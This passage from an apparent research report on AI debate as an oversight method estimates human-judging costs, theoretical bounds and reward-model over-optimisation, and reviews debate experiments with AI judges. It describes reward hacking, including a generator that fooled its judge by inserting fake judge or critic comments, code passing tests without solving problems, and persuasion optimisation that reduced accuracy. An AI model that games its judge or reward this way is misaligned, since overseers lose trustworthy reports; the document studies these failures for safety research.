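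Elo ratings give a rough way to separate the effect of the smaller goal from that of the better start. The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from, which corresponds to a lead of about 270 points, or roughly 75 verdicts per point. The final AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points ahead of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion. If a debater could gain 2,000 points at the same rate, it would need about 150,000 verdicts, or 38,000 hours. The final AlphaGo Zero came from the longer run, which used 29 million games, about 1,450 times the number of verdicts in the debate training. By this estimate, the smaller goal accounts for a factor of about eight, and the better start, together with everything else that differs, accounts for a factor of about 190. The number of verdicts needed per point would almost certainly rise as the debater improved,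 so 150,000 is probably too low. A point of Elo also may not mean the same in debate as in Go.

The Go results suggest a much smaller benefit from a good start, but they can't show how many verdicts pretraining saves in debate. AlphaGo Zero overtook the network that imitated human experts within 24 hours, a third of the way through its shorter run. If it produced games at a steady rate, starting at that network's level would have saved at most about a third of the games. But AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because random moves in Go still produce a winner, whereas a judge would have no reason to prefer either of two debaters that wrote random words. Without pretraining, the debaters couldn't learn from any number of verdicts.

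### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians have studied learning from comparisons under the name of duelling bandits. A learner has $K$ options and can only compare them two at a time, with noisy results. Suppose the best option beats each of the others with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. The learner can keep a current champion, compare it many times with each remaining option in turn, and keep whichever wins the majority. This finds the best option with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after about

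$$n = \frac{K-1}{2\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}$$

comparisons. To choose among 50 versions of a debater with $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 67,500 verdicts, more than three times the number in the debate training above. Better methods reduce the logarithm, but in the worst case no method avoids the factor $K/\Delta^2$.

The bound treats the options as unrelated, so a verdict on one gives no information about the rest, and the bound is useless for choosing among all the statements a language model could write. Analyses of preference-based reinforcement learning assume more structure. They often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an answer, and that people choose the answer with the higher reward more often as the difference in reward grows. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward then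 typically grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by factors that include how well the compared answers cover those the trained policy will give. It doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. But for a language model, nobody knows the features or how many there are. Coverage is also a problem, because a debater that improves makes arguments unlike the ones people have already compared.

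For self-play, the standard model is a zero-sum Markov game. The game has $S$ states, and in each of them one player chooses among $A$ actions and the other among $B$. An algorithm called Nash V-learning finds strategies within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium using a number of samples that grows as

$$\frac{S(A+B)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the length of the game. In a debate, a state is everything said so far. Even if the debaters make only four statements and choose each from 50 candidates, there are 127,551 states in which one of them must speak. One debater then has 50 choices and the silent one has a single choice, to wait. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression comes to about 650 million.

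Such a figure can be far from what training needs in practice. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, yet a few million games were enough to train AlphaGo Zero, because its neural network applies what it learns in one position to similar ones. The bound assumes instead that the player learns about each state separately. It also takes the rewards as given. The theorem therefore still holds when the judge of a debate is biased, but the debaters then reach an equilibrium in persuading that judge, and the winning statements may be false.

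The $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor is the part of these bounds most likely to carry over to language models. It matches the calculation for detecting an improvement, and it implies that a developer who wants to halve the remaining error should expect to need about four times as many verdicts. The constant in front has to come from experiments.

### Expertise and delay

A large AI company could afford $123 million for an important training run, and about 2,500 people working full-time for three months could supply the 1.2 million hours. It could hardly repeat this for every experiment, and researchers usually have many failed runs before a successful one. Askell also described a trade-off between the number of judges and their quality, since more verdicts from a badly biased or dishonest judge may not help at all. She expected developers to use a trained and vetted pool of people, which would limit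 how fast they could recruit.

Debate should reduce the need for specialists, because the debaters are supposed to explain whatever the judge has to know. But in one of the informal debates at OpenAI, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. However, a judge who asks questions has to be present for the whole debate, which takes longer than reading a transcript.

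Extra judges shorten the wait only up to a point. SPIRAL, the experiment with simple language games, trained for 400 steps and used 128 game results in each. If people had judged debates instead, 128 judges working at once could have finished a step in 15 minutes. The next step would have to wait for their verdicts, because its debates come from the model updated with those verdicts. The judging for the whole run would therefore take at least 100 hours, or 12 or 13 working days, no matter how many more people the developer hired.

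Developers can avoid most of the waiting by using fewer, larger batches, but then the verdicts lag behind the model. One iteration of the debate training by Arnesen and colleagues used about 10,000 verdicts. Fifty people working 25 hours a week would need two weeks to supply them. If the model keeps training in the meantime, on older verdicts or on a prediction of the new ones, the judges are reading arguments from an earlier version. Their verdicts are still correct about those debates, but they are less useful for judging the arguments the model would make now and don't cover any new trick it has learned.

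Arnesen and colleagues reused old verdicts. For the second iteration, they combined the new comparisons with those from the first and trained again from the original starting model. This gets more use out of each verdict, and it worked for two iterations. But in a longer run, more and more of the data would come from debaters much weaker than the current one.

### Can debate compete?

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes data efficiency as an obstacle to extending reinforcement learning's success from simulated environments to real ones. This is also a commercial problem, because developers may choose the faster, simulated self-play that worried Irving and colleagues if it gives a more capable system, even if the result is less safe. Debate would then fail as a safety measure because developers didn't use it, even if no one had shown it to be ineffective.

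Arcadia Alignment generated debates for about a cent each, and a 15-minute human verdict at $20 an hour would add $5 to that. A million dollars therefore buys 100 million debates without human judges, or about 200,000 with them. A method that learns from unjudged or program-judged games could be hundreds of times less efficient per game and still cost less.

Irving and colleagues replied to the more general worry that debate would make systems weaker. They argued that trying to refute one's own argument is a good way to think, so practice at debate might improve a model. Training directly for the answer may also be harder than it looks, because it often requires auxiliary networks that the finished system doesn't use. And people might prefer to wait for a system that can explain its answers, if the delay was acceptable. Even if these replies are right, human verdicts would be no faster or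 cheaper, and the last reply depends on every leading developer being willing to wait.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has since confirmed part of the worry. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check millions of answers without waiting for a person. RLVR differs somewhat from the competitor that Irving and colleagues imagined, since it usually starts with a model trained on human writing and trains it further on tasks that people care about. It can still reward the wrong thing, such as a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

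Computing can limit training even when verdicts need little human time. According to Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, matching the gain from using 100 times as much computing when a model answers questions typically takes 10,000 times as much computing in reinforcement learning. He argues that the early gains were rapid because they came from a very low starting point, and that such increases in computing will soon be impractical. He is projecting from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, and better training methods could change the ratio. If the projection holds, computing will limit RLVR much as human time limits debate. That would favour debate only if models learned more from its verdicts per unit of computing, which nobody has shown.

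RLVR competes directly with debate only where a program can check the answer, and developers have little need for a human judge on those questions. If skill learned on checkable problems carries over to questions such as whether a research plan is sound, a company can get capable advice on such questions without paying for many human verdicts, although nothing in the training would have rewarded the advice for being honest. If it doesn't carry over, the company needs another source of judgement, and the cheapest is feedback from another AI model. Using that feedback would replace the human judge but not necessarily debate, since a developer can keep the two debaters and let a model decide who won, as Arnesen and colleagues did.

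## Can a model trained on human verdicts stand in for the judge?

Irving and colleagues proposed saving human time by training a reward model on human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. RLHF uses the same technique. The main difficulty is that a reward model is most reliable on debates similar to those people have already judged, and training keeps producing different ones.

### How a reward model learns

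A person compares two answers, or the two sides of a debate, and picks the better one. The reward model reads the same text and gives each side a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the scores into the probability that a person prefers $A$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

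$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log P(w \succ l)$$

where the sum runs over all the verdicts, $w$ is the side the person chose and $l$ is the other side.

Suppose the model scores Alice's side of a debate at 1.2 and Bob's at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that Alice wins with probability 0.69. If the judge chooses Alice, the verdict adds 0.37 to the loss, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the judge chooses Bob, it adds 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards each other about twice as hard. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores would change neither.

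After training, the model can score debates that nobody has read. Each debater's reward can be its own score minus its opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum.

The formula puts everything on one scale, so if people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. This problem affects a debate judge less if it reads the whole exchange, because it can then score the same argument high against one reply and low against another.

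### The 2017 experiments

Earlier researchers had tried learning rewards from human preferences on simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks. While the policy acted and trained on the rewards predicted by a reward model, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and the reward model retrained on all the comparisons collected so far. Each comparison took three to five seconds.

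| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Reliable backflips, with under an hour of human time |

Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of their agent's behaviour. They estimate that the reward model reduced the need for human feedback by a factor of about 1,000. In Enduro, a driving game, they taught an agent to keep level with other cars using roughly 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames, or about one per 3,000 frames. They also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

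For an Atari game, the comparisons cost about $36 and the computing about $25, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that saving more human time would bring little benefit. For debate, 5,500 verdicts at 15 minutes and $5 each would take 1,375 hours and cost $27,500. A two-second game clip also shows nearly everything a person needs to judge it, whereas a debate may depend on a fact or inference the judge has never encountered.

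### From thousands of comparisons to millions

The number of comparisons grew quickly once researchers applied the method to language. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used about 65,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2, a family of chat models it released in 2023.

Some developers also used signals that people had produced for other reasons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such training data, Bai and colleagues first trained their reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with users' votes as the preference signal. They then used their own crowdworkers' verdicts, leaving out comparisons in which the worker gave the weakest preference the scale allowed. In self-play, where the two sides are evenly matched, the same rule might discard many verdicts that each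 took a person 15 minutes.

Most of the growth since then has come from AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models labelled far more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. This stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. The rest of the process used no more human labels. The best model outperformed every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. Another, built on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.1% on a benchmark of pairs with an unambiguously correct answer. An opponent's objections might make the right choice easier to recognise, but these tests don't include them.

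Reward models do not always need bigger datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) starts with about 109,000 public preference pairs and uses 50,000 to teach a reward model by example and 5,000 difficult ones for reinforcement learning. Some pairs come from people, while others consist of a program and a copy with a deliberately inserted bug. The number of preference pairs therefore no longer measures how much human judgement went into a reward model.

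### Over-optimisation

A policy trained against a reward model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 90,000 were available for training smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

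They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. With both methods, the true reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even though the predicted reward was still rising. The curves follow

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

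for best-of-$n$ and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy's answers differ from the old one's. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly with the number of answers.

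The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how much true reward the policy gains per unit of distance before the reward model's errors start to dominate. It is lower when the reward model is noisy, because some of the optimisation then selects answers that scored too high by chance instead of good answers. Under simple assumptions, this noise shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses. The decline in true reward comes from $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

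Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which the true reward peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gain falls to zero at a distance of 5. A more robust reward model has a lower $\beta$, so the policy can move further before it gets worse.

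More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the exploitation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same ones instead of one didn't help. Some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted part of the finding about the 2,000-comparison threshold, so that number may be specific to this setup.

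Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the missing relationship. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a developer has $M$ comparisons to learn from. The policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$, measured as KL divergence. They prove that the gain cannot exceed

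$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to any one question. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. The table gives the limit for $p = 1$, the most favourable case.

| Human comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence | Limit on the gain | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
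| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 250 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4σ | 250,000 |

Increasing the number of verdicts a thousandfold raises the limit by less than 40%. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a given question, the limit starts lower and rises faster, from 2.5σ to 4.5σ with the same increase in verdicts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish sharply, but it barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic forms. The pattern also held after they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They optimised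 by selecting or reweighting existing answers rather than training a policy.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the decline seen with these methods.

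### Why self-play is a hard case

Self-play trains two debaters that can find errors in the reward model, whereas ordinary RLHF trains only one policy. Each debater gains from any error that the other has not yet learned to exploit. The opponent could point out the exploit, but this works only if the reward model rewards it for doing so. If no judged debate contained a similar exploit, the reward model has had no examples from which to learn to reward that objection.

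Self-play also removes a warning sign that developers have in RLHF, where they can become suspicious if the predicted reward climbs too high. In a zero-sum game between two copies of a debater, the rewards average zero even if both copies learn the same trick. The developer can still measure how far the policy has moved, but needs human verdicts to find out whether it has passed the peak.

The reward model's errors matter more when the debaters are evenly matched. Suppose its estimate of the difference between two sides has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5. The model then picks the wrong winner about 2% of the time when one side is better by 1.0, and 34% of the time when the lead is only 0.2.

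The published curves may understate the danger for debate training, which specifically rewards skill at influencing a judge. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model, because their policies were too weak to do so, and they warn against extrapolating to stronger systems.

### Fresh verdicts

The usual remedy is to have people judge some of the current policy's games and retrain the reward model on the results. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this step, using only comparisons from the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal from the early comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why such failures appear late in training. The first policy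 mostly writes poor answers, so a reward model trained on them is trained on few comparisons between good ones.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds of retraining, assuming that the policy moves an equal distance in each round and that every new reward model is as good as the first:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

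The new term offsets part of the decline. The peak is now at $d^* = k\,e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, so twice as many rounds would let the policy travel twice as far and gain twice as much. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely. Retraining also doesn't reduce the losses from noise, which are part of $\alpha$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a simulation of four rounds with small models. In each round, a larger reward model took the place of people and labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation became milder each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. The proportional growth in the formula therefore did not last long in this setup.

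Training on the verdicts from every round worked much better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting from the original policy in each round was also reliable, although it discards earlier progress. With other starting points, the policy often could not recover from early over-optimisation. Arnesen and colleagues used all the verdicts and restarted from the original policy in their two iterations of debate training.

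Nobody has established how many human verdicts a round of debate training needs. If each round needed 2,000, the threshold in Gao and colleagues' experiments, ten rounds would take 20,000 verdicts and 5,000 hours. Arnesen and colleagues used almost exactly that many verdicts in their whole debate training, so a reward model would save no verdicts at that scale. In a run of 5 million games, however, people would judge only one game in 250. A reward model is therefore most useful for long runs, but those are also the runs in which the debaters move furthest from the debates that people judged at the start.

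The number of human verdicts needed per round might fall as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of new comparisons each time the length of the run doubled. The total then grows logarithmically, so going from one million steps to two million takes about as many comparisons as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This schedule suited robots and video games with a fixed goal, but debaters may keep inventing arguments, and a new kind of argument late in training could require as many verdicts as an early one.

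### A reward model trained on human persuasion

Researchers have already used human judgements to optimise arguments on a large scale, though with one AI persuader instead of two debaters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured success by the change in opinion compared with a control group.

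The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. The reward model then chose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and new participants judged the results.

The effect on opinion grew by 2.3 percentage points for open models with only basic conversational training and by about 0.6 points for commercial models with extensive training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Imitating successful conversations produced no significant gain. The reward model's predictions were good enough to improve results with people who had not supplied the training data, at least under this mild form of optimisation.

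In the open models, the same selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the same study, instructing a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product. The reward model predicted opinion change fairly well, so this was not the kind of error that the over-optimisation curves describe. Opinion change does not depend only on truth, so more verdicts of the same kind would not have solved the problem. The loss of accuracy might be smaller in a debate, where an opponent could challenge the false claims and the judge would be asked who was right, but this study had no opponent and could not test that.

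### Is judging easier to learn than debating?

Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to need less data than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Using a reward model would save a lot of human judging if a reliable one needs far fewer verdicts than the debaters need games.

The robot and Atari experiments support the idea that a model can stand in for the judge, since hundreds or thousands of human comparisons guided millions of steps. The model can also be much smaller than the policy it trains. In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, a reward model with 12 million parameters improved policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner. But they tried only two policy sizes, and a reward model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily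 need fewer verdicts.

The MNIST experiment in the 2018 proposal shows that the judge can instead be the part that needs the data. Its judge for six-pixel debates trained on 3.84 million randomly masked views of digits, with many images repeated. The debaters needed no training data because they found their moves by search. The game was small enough for search to replace learning, but debates in language are not.

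A more general objection is that, in self-play, the reward model must withstand debaters that look for the cases it gets wrong. A person may find a typical debate easy to judge, and a reward model may soon predict those verdicts well. But accuracy on typical debates is little evidence that the model will withstand such debaters, as the MNIST judge's weakness for 8s and 9s showed.

An experiment could settle much of the question. Researchers would choose questions with known answers, collect 16,000 human verdicts on debates, and train four reward models on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and all 16,000 of them. They would then train a separate pair of debaters against each reward model for several hundred thousand games. At three points in each run, people who didn't know the answers would judge about 1,100 new debates, enough to detect a drop from 80% to 75% in how often they agreed with the reward model.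 The known answers would show whether the debaters were becoming more truthful. A parallel run with one AI arguing alone would show whether having an opponent makes verdicts easier to predict.

If the reward model trained on 4,000 verdicts still agreed with people at the end, that would strongly support the 2018 claim. If even the one trained on 16,000 stopped agreeing with people early, the reward model would need a steady supply of new verdicts, and the saving would depend on how many it needed. Without the parallel run, the experiment would take 29,200 verdicts, or about 7,300 hours and $146,000 at $20 an hour.

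## What happens when debaters are trained against an AI judge?

In RLAIF, a language model takes the place of the human judge. Anthropic introduced an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model decides which of two answers fits them better. Human judgement goes into the principles and the judge model's training, but nobody has to read the individual answers.

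AI verdicts are far cheaper than human ones. Arcadia Alignment's judge cost about 0.006 cents per debate, while a 15-minute human verdict costs $5, enough to pay for about 80,000 of the AI judge's verdicts. That judge wrote only one token per debate, and a judge that writes out its reasoning first costs more. AI judges are also much faster. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

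A policy can learn to exploit an AI judge's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. The main question about debate training with an AI judge is therefore whether having an opposing debater makes the judge harder to fool.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes an early attempt. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, reduced here to two options each. The debaters, versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2, could read the passage, but the judge could not. Each debater wrote one speech for an assigned answer without seeing the other's speech. Software checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

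The reward depended on the judge's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If the judge gave the two answers logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the debaters received

$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A$$

This game is zero-sum, and each verdict rewards the debaters by how strongly the judge preferred one side.

The debaters became more persuasive, and later versions beat earlier ones. But for any given version of the judge, accuracy wasn't strongly related to the debaters' skill. When Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers alongside the debaters, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that never saw the debates stayed at about 67%, even with the same training. The gain therefore came from learning to evaluate debates, using 1,586 questions with known answers. It doesn't show that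 training the debaters helps when nobody knows the answer.

Arnesen and colleagues found a gain from training only the debaters. Their questions also came from QuALITY, but their debater was Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and it could reply to its opponent in a second turn. Radhakrishnan had suggested that better debaters did not help the judge because the models of the time were not capable enough. Arnesen's result with such a small model makes that explanation less likely, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

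The judge was GPT-4 Turbo with further training on human verdicts. Without this training, it gave overconfident probabilities and was too easy to persuade in consultancy. In this comparison condition, one AI argues for one answer with no opponent. The consultant was right half the time, but the judge agreed with it 72% of the time. Training on human verdicts corrected much of this bias, even though about 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

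### Branching rollouts and graded verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues collect four verdicts from alternative versions of one debate, a method they call "branching rollouts". Suppose the judge's confidence in the target debater's side is 80% and 60% in the two debates that begin with one opening speech, and 50% and 30% in the two that begin with another. Each opening speech scores the average of its two debates, so the first comparison is 70% against 40%. The other two comparisons are between second speeches, 80% against 60% and 50% against 30%.

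The policy learned from these pairs through a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method. Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. The modified version converts the difference in scores into a target probability:

$$P_{\text{target}} = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big)$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the scores of the two speeches, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then adjusts the policy so that the following probability comes closer to the target:

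$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)$$

The speeches are $y_0$ and $y_1$, and $x$ is everything the debater had read before writing them. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a speech under the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting policy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the current policy close to the starting one. A small extra term pushes up the probability of the better speech.

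With $\gamma = 7$, the value used for debate, the opening speeches in the example have a target of 0.89. Two speeches whose scores differ by one percentage point have a target of 0.52, so the pair has almost no effect. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs as clear wins. After one round of training, two other variants that used the judge's confidence beat the ordinary version in 71% and 67% of debates. Both narrowly lost to the variant that Arnesen and colleagues adopted. A policy can therefore learn more from the same verdicts if they include the judge's confidence and that confidence is well calibrated.

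### What made the judge more accurate

The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between fully trained debaters than on debates between their starting versions. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such gain. The table shows the judge's accuracy for debate and three forms of consultancy, averaged over model versions from different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
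|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer in separate readings, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, from consultants who can't see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers, from debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the 9-point advantage over single consultancy therefore comes from reading both sides. At most two points come from refutation, and even those may come from a difference in training, because the consultants had practised without an opponent. The judge was just as accurate on one-turn debates, where neither side could reply. These results offer only weak support for the theory of Irving and colleagues, which relies on refutation. A small model may be bad at refutation, or the judge may ignore good replies,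 and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Having an opponent affected what the models learned. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial version did, whereas the consultants, who had no opponent, quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters had apparently learned fewer tricks that worked only on their own judge, though they could still have learned some that fool both.

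These two experiments assign positions, so one debater always has to defend a false answer. They measure how well a judge can use the debate. But users normally see only the answer, so it also matters whether training makes the answers more accurate.

### A generator and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answers. They trained this model, the policy, on competition mathematics and used the known answers only to measure the results. The policy was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

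Each debate has four steps:

1. The policy acts as the generator. It reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same policy acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward $r$ is the fraction of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$.

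If the generator wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the players' interests are still exactly opposed.

To assign credit, the training software picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and plays out the rest of the debate from each. Adding turns therefore doesn't multiply the number of verdicts needed, as it does with branching rollouts, but each set of verdicts trains only one turn.

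Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. RLVR on the known answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference between the AI judge alone and RLVR. Kenton and colleagues combined four debate runs with slightly different settings and compared them with three runs without a critic and one of RLVR. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

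The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more training steps. This stability matters most on questions without known answers, where a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for judgement unrelated to the truth:

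$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts all of them along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80%, but its MCC is only 0.40 because it misses most of the mistakes. The judge's MCC fell steadily in training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

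When there was no critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn this trick, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

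Debate training was also slower than training without a critic. To keep it stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Training both roles in one model may also make them interfere with each other, but separate models would need twice the memory. Debate therefore took more steps to reach its peak and improved less per game along the way, though its peak was higher.

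Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared. They had generators and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other, because a stable win rate in self-play can hide changes in both players. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the generator for about 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. They also told the generator to give wrong answers, to test whether the incentives could overcome bad instructions. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction but recovered to a similar peak, and it ended up ignoring the instruction. This is a mild test, because a model that follows a bad prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

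### A critic that fools the judge

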